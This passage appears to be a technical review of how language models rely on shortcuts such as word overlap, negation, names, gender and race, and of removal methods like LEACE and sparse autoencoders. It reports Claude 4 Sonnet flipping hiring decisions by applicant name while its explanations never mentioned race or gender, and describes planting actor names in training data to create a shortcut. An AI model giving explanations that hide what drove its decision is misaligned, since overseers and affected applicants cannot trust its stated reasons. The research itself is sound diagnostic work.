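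All these HANS scores come from BERT and models of its generation, so they aren't a guide to current systems. Somewhat newer models can still learn the shortcut if most of their training data fit it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, on selections of MNLI in which up to 99% of the pairs fitted an overlap rule, with high overlap defined as above the median. At 99%, Llama scored 95.8% on pairs that fit the rule and 81.1% on a balanced set, while Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3%. Ordinary MNLI is far less skewed, so these gaps don't measure how much a model trained on the full dataset relies on overlap.

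### Debiased models and easier probing

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that when a training method made a model do better on HANS, information about overlap usually became easier to extract from the model's hidden states. We might have expected that information to fade.

The methods they studied, known as debiasing methods, train a weak model alongside the main one. The weak model is either too small or too poorly trained to learn much except shortcuts, or it receives only the shortcut features as input. The main model then pays less for its errors on examples that the weak model gets right. In one method, debiased focal loss, the loss on each example is

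−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and the main model give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, an example on which the weak model is 90% confident in the right answer has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01. If the weak model gives the right answer only 20%, the weight is 0.8² = 0.64. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the shortcut fails.

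To measure how easily a probe can extract overlap, Mendelson and Belinkov use compression instead of accuracy alone. Imagine sending someone a list of labels that say whether each pair has complete overlap, when the receiver already has the hidden states. With two equally common labels and no other help, each label costs one bit. But sender and receiver can both train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 then costs only −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits. Compression is the ratio of the two totals:

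compression = bits needed without the probe / bits needed with it

A compression of 1 means that the hidden states don't help encode the labels. At a compression of 3.2, encoding a thousand labels takes about 310 bits, and at 4.9 it takes about 200. Compression is higher when a probe learns from few examples, so it can distinguish models whose probes all end up with similar accuracy.

Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on MNLI with and without debiasing, five times each, and probed the vector that feeds the final classifier. The table shows some of the results for complete overlap. TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, served as the weak model.

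| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Non-entailed HANS pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | |
| Pretrained BERT, no MNLI training | 1.9 | 77.4% | |
| Ordinary MNLI training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss with TinyBERT, trained together | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

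All eight debiased models scored higher on HANS and had higher compression than models with ordinary training. In one method, raising γ from 1 to 4 steadily increased compression.

The evidence that more debiasing goes with more extractable bias is weaker. Across the debiased models, the correlation between compression and improvement was 0.36 for overlap on MNLI, and it ranged from −0.26 to 0.76 over seven combinations of dataset and feature. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level. The negative correlation was for negation words on MNLI, where some models had higher compression without doing better on the hard test examples. On SNLI, two debiased models did better on HANS than the ordinary model, although overlap was harder to extract from them.

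These results concern what the hidden states encode. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't remove overlap from any model, so their study can't tell us whether the debiased models use the information. There are a few ways to read it:

- Debiasing may change only the last step of the prediction and leave a shortcut in the representation for the classifier to ignore. This is close to Mendelson and Belinkov's own view, which is that unbiased predictions are a poor sign of unbiased hidden states.
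- The model may need the information to do the task properly. To reject "The lawyer visited the doctors", it helps to notice that this is one of the suspicious cases in which all the words match. Mendelson and Belinkov allow for this too, and say that greater extractability isn't necessarily bad.
- Debiased models may encode everything more clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov checked nine other properties, such as tense and sentence length, and on average found small increases that were mostly within the variation between runs. This can't explain much of the jump from 3.2 to 4.9.

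The probe might also be detecting the model's prediction rather than overlap, since complete overlap and entailment are correlated in MNLI. Mendelson and Belinkov report that they found the same trends when they probed examples with each label separately, which makes this less likely. Choosing between the first two interpretations requires intervening on the overlap information and observing the effect.

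### Removing the parts of BERT that compare words

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) removed attention heads from BERT by replacing each head's output with its average over the training data. The model had trained on MNLI long enough to do well on parts of HANS, with 86.7% accuracy on swaps of subject and object.

They began by searching for smaller networks inside the trained model. An optimiser chose heads and layers to remove while keeping the predictions close to those of the full model, and they repeated the search with 12 random seeds. With half of the components removed, the smaller networks were all within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS varied widely. On pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", it ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, accuracy on MNLI was still around 75%, but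 the networks failed almost completely on the non-entailed HANS pairs.

Nine heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, survived in every one of these networks, including those that failed on HANS. Four of the nine mostly connect words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, so they seem to compute word overlap. All nine were already present in training just before the model began to improve on HANS.

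If these heads did nothing except supply a shortcut, removing them from the full model should improve its accuracy on HANS. For most of them the opposite happened:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Swaps of subject and object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
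| All three of these | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Removing one of BERT's 144 heads lowers accuracy by 41 points on swaps and by almost nothing on MNLI. The average for heads outside the core serves as a control, much as random directions do in a concept removal test, and shows that removing just any head would not have this effect. With all three heads removed, the model gets 3.6% of the swaps right because it answers "entailment" nearly every time, so it looks more like a model that follows the overlap rule than it did before.

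A small invented model shows how this can happen. Let g be a rough measure of how alike the two sentences are, and let m be a signal that records which words match. Later heads use m to check whether matching words have the same role in both sentences, and s is 1 if the roles are swapped and 0 if they aren't. The log-odds of entailment are

2g − 4ms

For pairs with complete overlap, g and m are both 1. The table gives the probability of entailment.

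| Change to the model | Entailed pair (s = 0) | Swapped pair (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Set m to 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Set m and g to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Removing m leaves g, the crude impression of similarity, and takes away the only information that could correct it. Removing g as well eliminates the shortcut, but the model can then only guess. Neither removal produces a model that reasons about the sentences without the shortcut, because sound reasoning starts from the same matching words. Overlap therefore behaves like a feature that is necessary but not sufficient, which fits the second reading of the probing results, that a better model needs information about overlap.

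The core is more useful for some sentences than for others. Removing head 10 of layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" sentences from 33.0% to 41.1% but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.8 points. Removing a head is less precise than erasing a concept from the hidden states, because a head carries information about more than one feature. The drop on MNLI may come partly from losing something else, such as word order.

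Still, the pattern appears in more than one dataset. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, removing head 0 of layer 4 from another BERT model lowered accuracy from 14.8% to 3.3% on misleading pairs with high word overlap, and by one percentage point on ordinary pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues report similar findings for RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they urge caution about applying these findings to models with seven billion parameters or more.

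### Erasing negation from BERT

There is less evidence from removal for negation. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, April 2026) studies which layers change most when a model learns a new task, and includes a small experiment with LEACE. Billa fitted LEACE to sentences labelled for negation and erased the resulting direction from BERT at each of its 12 layers in turn.

One check used a ranking task based on natural language inference, in which BERT had to prefer one sentence pair to another. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, but averaged over the deeper layers, erasing it improved the ranking. Billa suggests that at some layers the erasure removes misleading similarities between the vectors that summarise the texts. Billa lists this result as one of three failures among 11 checks of whether each erasure affected the right task.

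The drop at layer 6 is hard to interpret. BERT started only nine points above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Losing all information about negation should bring accuracy down to about 50%, so a fall to 45.7% suggests either noise or some other disturbance. Billa's distance measurements also fit badly with a large effect at this layer. Erasure shrank the distance between paired sentences that differ in negation by only 3% at layer 6, compared with about 10% at layer 11 and almost nothing for random directions. Billa reports no accuracy for random directions to compare with the 45.7%.

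This experiment doesn't test whether a model uses "not" as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction". The ranking seems to use the similarity of BERT's summary vectors, with no classifier trained on MNLI, so the model couldn't have learned the shortcut from inference labels. Kumar and colleagues did erase negation from classifiers trained on MNLI, but they chose clean classifiers because these couldn't have learned the shortcut. Billa treats the whole erasure analysis only as supporting evidence, which seems right.

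### When the shortcut and the task have separate directions

Removal is safest when a feature has its own direction in the hidden states. Singh proposes that this geometry can also show which shortcuts are harmful. At each layer, Singh trains one linear probe for the task label and another for the shortcut, and calculates

alignment = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

where w_c and w_s are the weights of the two probes. This is the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so it is 0 if the directions are orthogonal (at right angles). Singh's hypothesis is that a shortcut does most harm when the two directions align in the deeper layers, and that a shortcut can be easy to read from the hidden states and still do little damage if they don't.

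Besides overlap in MNLI, the study used two artificial shortcuts in film reviews. One put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other began positive reviews with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The table compares alignment with the harm from training on data in which 99% of examples had the shortcut. Harm is the difference in accuracy between test examples with the shortcut and a test set where it is absent or balanced.

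| Shortcut | Alignment (Llama, Gemma) | Gap in accuracy, in points (Llama, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 0.28, 0.23 | 51, 39 |
| Word overlap | roughly 0.1 for both | 15, 11 |
| Speaker label | 0.007, 0.009 | 30, 15 |

Capital letters fit the hypothesis well. The speaker label doesn't. Its direction was almost exactly orthogonal to the task direction, and Singh describes the damage as limited, but Llama's gap of 30 points is twice as large as its gap for overlap, and Gemma's gap is larger too, at 15 points compared with 11. (The gaps for overlap and for the film reviews aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different tasks.)

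A simple example also shows why orthogonal directions can't guarantee safety. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state holds the task evidence t, the second holds the shortcut s, and the model's score is t + 2s. The two probes point along different axes, so their alignment is zero, yet the model weights the shortcut twice as heavily as the evidence. Alignment compares only the two probes and leaves out the direction that the classifier itself uses. Researchers can still use it to judge whether a linear removal of the shortcut is likely to remove task evidence too, and a value near zero suggests that it isn't.

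The probe directions are also rough estimates. For the film reviews, Singh trained and tested the probes on 100 examples, while the hidden states have more than a thousand dimensions. Many directions will separate so few examples perfectly, and the one training finds may not be the one the model uses.

Singh then tried to repair the models by adding a penalty on alignment to the training loss. Accuracy without the help of the shortcut rose in four settings:

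| Setting | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which would be a remarkable coincidence, since chance alone should move each accuracy by about a point with 2,000 test examples. All the experiments used a single random seed, and BERT's results on HANS vary considerably between training runs, so the gains need independent replication before anyone relies on them. The penalty had no useful effect on the speaker label, as we'd expect when there is almost no alignment to reduce. Even if the gains are replicated, they describe newly trained models and don't measure how much the original models relied on overlap.

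### Where both tests meet on one model

For word overlap, the closest work to a direct comparison is by Bhaskar and colleagues, who tested a single trained BERT on HANS before and after removing heads. However, HANS keeps the overlap and changes the correct answer, so it doesn't give an edit effect for overlap. The heads also carry other information, so removing them doesn't isolate overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava measured the edit effect of overlap on BERT and RoBERTa but removed nothing from either model. Joshi and colleagues removed overlap from RoBERTa-large but tested a newly trained classifier instead of the original one.

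The evidence on negation has an even larger gap. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa with label-preserving edits, while Kumar and colleagues removed negation from the hidden states of clean classifiers, and Billa removed it from those of a BERT without MNLI training. None of these studies ran both tests on one model that could have learned the shortcut. Singh ran behavioural tests and probes for capital letters and speaker labels on the same models, but did not remove either feature. Kumar and colleagues did change sentence length in the text and erase it from the hidden states of the same classifier, but they used synthetic sentences and a task about number words.

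Existing methods are enough for the missing experiment on negation. A researcher could take one copy of RoBERTa trained on MNLI, measure its response to edits that replace "not" without changing the label, fit LEACE on balanced data to remove negation from the hidden states, and then repeat the same edits.

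## Identity words, names and gender in text classification and hiring decisions

Some of the earliest edit tests of language classifiers swapped words for groups of people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) filled simple templates with different identity words. A toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because words like "gay" were more common in toxic comments than in others. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) compared how more than 200 systems scored sentences that differed only in a name or in a word such as "woman" or "man". Most systems consistently gave slightly higher scores to sentences about one group.

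BERT learned similar associations from CivilComments, as Ravuru and Srivastava found when they edited out words for demographic groups.

### Negative emotion in three abuse classifiers

An abuse classifier also has to consider the words around an identity word. "Muslims are disgusting" is hateful, while "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" objects to hate. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) studied three public RoBERTa classifiers, which they named after their training data: Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval. They tested the concept of negative emotion, mainly in descriptions of protected groups. Negative emotion is a legitimate sign of abuse, but a classifier shouldn't treat it as sufficient evidence of abuse.

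Their challenge set has 140 hateful sentences like the first example and 140 harmless ones like the second. They plot accuracy against the classifier's decision threshold, from 0 to 1, and subtract the area under the curve from 1. With equally many sentences of each kind, this works out to

score = ½ − ½ (mean probability for hateful sentences − mean probability for harmless ones)

Jigsaw scored 0.40, Civil Comments 0.41 and TweetEval 0.50. Jigsaw's average probability of abuse was therefore only about 20 percentage points higher for the hateful sentences, and TweetEval barely distinguished the two kinds of sentence.

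Nejadgholi and colleagues also looked inside the classifiers, but they measured sensitivity instead of removing anything. They trained a linear probe to separate the hidden states of sentences like "Muslims are disgusting" from those of random tweets, and took the probe's direction v as the concept. If e(x) is the hidden state that summarises a tweet and h is the classifier's score for abuse, the sensitivity is

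S(x) = ∇h(e(x)) · v

This is how fast the score rises as the hidden state moves towards the concept. Its average over 2,000 ordinary tweets, counting negative values as zero, was 0.15 for TweetEval, 0.05 for Civil Comments and 0.04 for Jigsaw.

Both methods pick out TweetEval as the worst of the three. With only three classifiers, two unrelated rankings would agree on the worst one a third of the time, so this is modest support for the internal measure. A second experiment used groups such as teachers and football players, and tested disgust, anger, sadness and fear separately. TweetEval came out worst again, but the methods disagreed about the other two. Jigsaw did better than Civil Comments on the challenge set for all four emotions, yet it had the higher sensitivity for all four. (The differences in sensitivity were small, and Jigsaw's values weren't significantly above those for random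 concepts.)

Sensitivity is also hard to compare between models, because a classifier whose scores cover a wider range will have larger derivatives. It measures the effect of adding a little of the concept to an ordinary tweet, while a removal test would take the concept out of texts that contain it. The two tests could give quite different results if the model's response isn't linear.

### Actor names planted in film reviews

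With real data, nobody knows in advance how much a classifier relies on a name. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided this problem by planting the shortcut themselves. They used a program to find actors' names in film reviews so that these could be replaced with others of the same gender. They put one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. The planted names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on this data to classify the reviews.

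The test put actors' names into reviews without changing their correct labels. Adding the "bad" actor's name to positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%, and adding the "good" actor's name to negative reviews lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. A shortcut that is rare in the training data can therefore still have a large effect on the texts that contain it.

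To find where the model processed the names, Eshuijs and colleagues ran it on the same review twice, once with the "bad" actor's name and once with a random name. They copied the output of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured the change in the final answer. Head 2 of layer 11 had by far the largest effect, followed by heads 10 and 6 of layer 10. Head 2 paid more attention to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured the label associated with the planted name. The first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, seems to supply the information about the actor that these heads use.

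Copying this whole pathway from a run with the "bad" actor into a run with a random name reproduced 57% of the loss of accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. The rest of the effect must have come through other pathways.

They then switched off the heads and repeated the name swaps. The losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Edit | Before | After switching off the heads |
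|---|---|---|
| "Bad" actor put into positive reviews | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| "Good" actor put into negative reviews | 40.9 | 11.3 |
| Average | 30 | 6 |

Accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point, so the heads weren't needed for judging ordinary reviews. The comparison uses the same model and the same edit before and after removing the heads, which makes it good evidence that most of the name's effect passed through a few heads. The result may be uneven because the detailed search for the heads used the "bad" actor in positive reviews, and the effect of the "good" actor's name may depend partly on other heads.

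A planted name is an easy case, though, because it is a single fixed string with no connection to a film's quality. Gender affects many words in a biography, and a model may need some of the same information for its task.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used only biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The gender and profession labels were therefore identical, so INLP or LEACE would delete information about both together.

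Their method, SHIFT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as words associated with women.

Marks and colleagues estimated how much each latent affected the classifier's answers and kept the 67 with the largest effects. A person then read the texts that most strongly activated each of these latents and judged whether the latent was relevant to profession. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, and SHIFT sets those to zero.

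They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. If p is the share of answers that match the profession and g the share that match the gender, the accuracy is p + g − ½ on people who fit the training pattern and p − g + ½ on people who don't. The published values of p and g give:

| Classifier | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
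|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After removing 55 latents | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After removal and further training | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. Removing gender from the hidden states raised its accuracy by 60 points on the people for whom gender gives the wrong answer. This gain is more convincing evidence of reliance on gender than a drop would be, because general damage to the hidden states could easily lower accuracy but is unlikely to raise it this much. The seven-point loss in the other column is harder to interpret, since the classifier would lose some accuracy there simply because it could no longer use gender.

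Part of SHIFT's success comes from using latents rather than neurons. When Marks and colleagues removed the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, chosen with the help of balanced data, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%, compared with 88.5% for SHIFT. But SHIFT depends on one person's judgements, and the autoencoders did not capture between 1% and 15% of the variance in the hidden states, so any information about gender in that remainder would stay there.

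In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned this procedure into a score for autoencoders. They start with a classifier that has learned both profession and gender, set a fixed number of latents (usually 20) to zero, and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on profession improves. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, and for most designs, those with 65,000 latents scored worse than those with 4,000.

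Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder splits a broad concept into many narrow ones, so removing 20 latents leaves more of the concept behind. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, generally improved with size, though its advantage appeared on Google's Gemma-2-2B and not on the much smaller Pythia-160M. If a researcher removes a few gender latents and sees little change, the result may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model's reliance on gender.

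### Names on job applications

The job-screening study by Karvonen and Marks is closer to real use. They gave 111 real information technology résumés names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. The models answered "yes" or "no". Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, which ranged from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness.

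The simple prompts contained little besides the résumé. The realistic ones added a company's name, text about its culture from its public careers page, and sometimes a location. The table shows how much more often each model chose Black applicants than White ones, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model chose White applicants more often.

| Model | Simple prompt | With text from Meta |
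|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −1 | 10 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 12 |

Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o also had little bias in the simple prompts but favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points with the text from Meta. They also favoured women over men, usually by less. An auditor who used only the simple prompts would have found almost no edit effect and might have concluded that these models ignore race, which would have been correct only for those prompts.

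Random flips should mostly cancel out in these signed differences, but the averages can still hide an effect. In the simple prompts, for example, Mistral favoured Black applicants by five points under the longest instruction and by at most two under each of the others.

The simple prompts also made the effect harder to see, because the four models in the table accepted 86% to 95% of applicants with those prompts, compared with 40% to 83% with the text from Meta. If a model is already confident in accepting an applicant, a small effect from the name won't change the decision.

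With the text from Meta, Gemma-3 12B chose about 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants, a difference of roughly 0.42 in log-odds. The same difference in log-odds would raise an acceptance rate of 86% to only about 90%, so high acceptance rates could shrink the ten-point gap by more than half. But the simple prompts should still have produced a gap of about four points, and the actual gap slightly favored White applicants, so the company text must also have changed how the model used the names.

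Asking models to reason before they answer fits this pattern. With the text from Meta, models that explained their decisions accepted between 72% and 93% of applicants, and Karvonen and Marks report that the bias disappeared. It came back when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For GPT-4o, however, their figures show that the bias only shrank, from between six and seven points without reasoning to almost four with it.

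In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender. It accepted "Tamika Williams", explaining that skills from a military career were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing, among other reasons, a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page to test whether they explained the direction of the bias, and the bias remained about the same size. The size of the bias and the ranking of the models both depend on the prompt. With text from General Motors and the instruction to be selective, Mistral's bias was about six points, half its size with Meta's text, while Gemma-2's rose from two points to five.

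No set of prompts can cover every situation, so a sign of hidden reliance inside the model would be useful. Karvonen and Marks used sparse autoencoders to look for one. In models that later became more biased, latents related to race or gender seemed to have more influence on the answer. But Karvonen and Marks don't draw a conclusion from this. They had few models and many ways to do the analysis, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

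### What a college affiliation signals

Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent discrimination, but other details can still reveal an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and added a line saying that the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are White (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are in the same city, as are Morehouse and Emory.

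They then removed race and gender from the models' hidden states with affine concept editing, using directions learned from a separate set of short invented scenarios. The table shows results with the text from Meta. It gives the advantage of Black applicants, or of applicants from historically Black colleges, in percentage points.

| Model | Names | Names, after removal | Colleges | Colleges, after removal |
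|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 12 | −1 | 8 | −1 |

We can't tell from the college edit alone why the models preferred Howard and Morehouse, because a college indicates prestige, region and field of study as well as race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge this, and say the best evidence that the models were responding to race is that removing directions learned from other data nearly abolished the effect. Removal is useful here because it helps to interpret an edit that changes several things at once. But there are at least two other explanations.

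The first is that the removal damaged the model so much that it stopped responding to small details. A control with random directions would help rule this out, but Karvonen and Marks don't report one. Some of their figures suggest that the removal did more than neutralise race. In the test with names, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%. If the removal had only moved every applicant to a point halfway between Black and White, the rate should have stayed close to 54%. With one instruction, the model accepted 43% of White and 56% of Black applicants before the removal, and 72% of White and 73% of Black applicants after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain why both rates ended up far above either starting rate.

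However, the higher acceptance rate doesn't explain why the bias disappeared. At an acceptance rate of 67%, the original difference of 0.42 in log-odds would still produce a gap of about nine points, but the observed gap was close to zero. General damage also seems unlikely in the other models. Gemma-2 and Mistral lost less than half a percentage point on the MMLU knowledge test, while the college effect fell from two points to about zero in Gemma-2 and from eight points to about minus one in Mistral. A random direction would also overlap very little with whatever distinguishes the colleges. The missing control is a weakness, but running it probably wouldn't overturn the result.

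The other possibility is that the race directions also encode prestige, or something else that the model associates with race. This is less likely with the invented scenarios than with real résumés, because the rest of the text doesn't depend on the applicant's race and so can't introduce a correlation between race and prestige. But if a model infers from a name that someone probably attended a certain kind of college, the average difference between the groups will still include that inference.

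Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for race and one for another attribute, and the model's decision uses only the second. Changing a White-associated name to a Black-associated one moves the state by (2, 1), because the model also infers the other attribute from the name. The direction learned from names is (2, 1)/√5. If changing the college also moves the state by (2, 1), removing this direction deletes the whole change, and the college's effect on the decision falls from 1 to 0 even though the decision never used the race coordinate.

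If the college instead moves the state by (2, 3), because it carries more information about the other attribute than a name does, removal leaves (−0.8, 1.6). The effect on the decision then falls by only about half, from 3 to 1.6. The near-disappearance of the college effect is therefore good evidence that the colleges influenced the decision through the same information as the names, but weaker evidence that this information is race alone.

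Prestige is also an unlikely explanation because Georgetown and Emory usually rank higher in national league tables, so a model that rewarded prestige should have preferred their graduates. The removal took out gender along with race, which makes "race directions" a slightly inaccurate name for what was removed. Morehouse is a college for men and the models tended to favour women, so gender should have reduced the advantage of the historically Black colleges.

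A researcher could test whether prestige explains the preference for Howard and Morehouse by learning a prestige direction from colleges that differ in selectivity but have similar student populations. If removing that direction left the preference intact, that would be much stronger evidence against the prestige explanation. Swapping a selective college for a less selective one after removing race would also help show whether the removal had damaged the model.

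### Race directions that depend on the prompt

The argument about colleges holds only if a direction learned in one setting still represents race in another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that it often does not. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications with names that suggested Asian, Black, Latino or White applicants.

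Their bias score compares a model's decisions on the same qualifications under a name from each of four racial groups. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all applicants and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if the four decisions always match and 50 if every application succeeds with two groups and fails with the other two. A model that rejects everyone also gets 0, so the score is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

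They used text edits to find the part of the hidden state that represents race. The method, distributed alignment search, works with pairs of applicants:

1. Run the model on applicant A with B's name and record the answer.
2. Run the model on A and B separately, and save the hidden state of the last token at one layer.
3. Replace part of A's hidden state with the same part of B's: h′ = P⊥h_A + Ph_B, where P projects onto the candidate subspace (a set of directions) and P⊥ projects onto everything else.
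4. Adjust the subspace until the answer from h′ matches the answer recorded in the first step.

For Gemma, swapping the learned subspace gave the same answer as changing the name in up to 85% of test cases for university admissions, where chance is about 50%. The subspace had 500 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions. Nguyen and Tan replaced the subspace's contents with the average over all groups to remove race.

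They then applied the subspace learned from admissions to three other settings. The table shows Gemma's bias score and, in brackets, the percentage-point change in its acceptance rate. The random control deletes 500 random dimensions.

| Setting | Original | Race averaged | Random dimensions deleted | Whole hidden state averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, same prompt | 13.5 | 5.8 (+5) | 0 (−55) | 11.9 (−1) |
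| Job applications | 7.3 | 2.7 (+4) | 4.0 (+6) | 20.7 (−38) |
| Admissions, written as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 (−37) | 6.5 (+23) | 15.2 (−8) |
| Admissions, race stated directly | 22.3 | 4.8 (+21) | 23.0 (−5) | 5.1 (+16) |

Averaging race worked well on the original prompt. When the same information appeared as a list, the intervention made the model reject nearly everyone, so the low bias score has no practical value. On job applications, averaging race reduced the bias by 63%, but deleting random dimensions reduced it by 46% and changed the acceptance rate about as much as averaging race did. Only a small part of the improvement can therefore be credited to race, although Nguyen and Tan count this transfer as a success.

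The random control deletes information, while the main method replaces it with an average, so the two aren't exactly matched. Deleting the race subspace in the job applications made the model reject almost everyone. Replacing 500 random dimensions with their averages would be a fairer comparison.

The last row also shows that two reasonable ways of signalling race can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model favours White applicants. When names suggested race, Gemma accepted 62% of White applicants for university, the highest rate of the four groups. When the prompt stated the applicant's race and gave no name, it accepted 19%, by far the lowest.

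It isn't clear why the directions in Karvonen and Marks transferred to new prompts so much better than the subspace in Nguyen and Tan. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, with 12 to 27 billion parameters, and edited every token and layer with one direction each for race and gender. Nguyen and Tan's training method may be part of the reason. It favors any subspace of the last token that reproduces the change in the answer, and by that token the model has already started to compute its decision. The subspace may therefore encode the effect of a name on one kind of decision, as well as race itself. If so, it would predict the edit effect well on the prompt it was trained on and poorly on others, which is roughly what Nguyen and Tan found.
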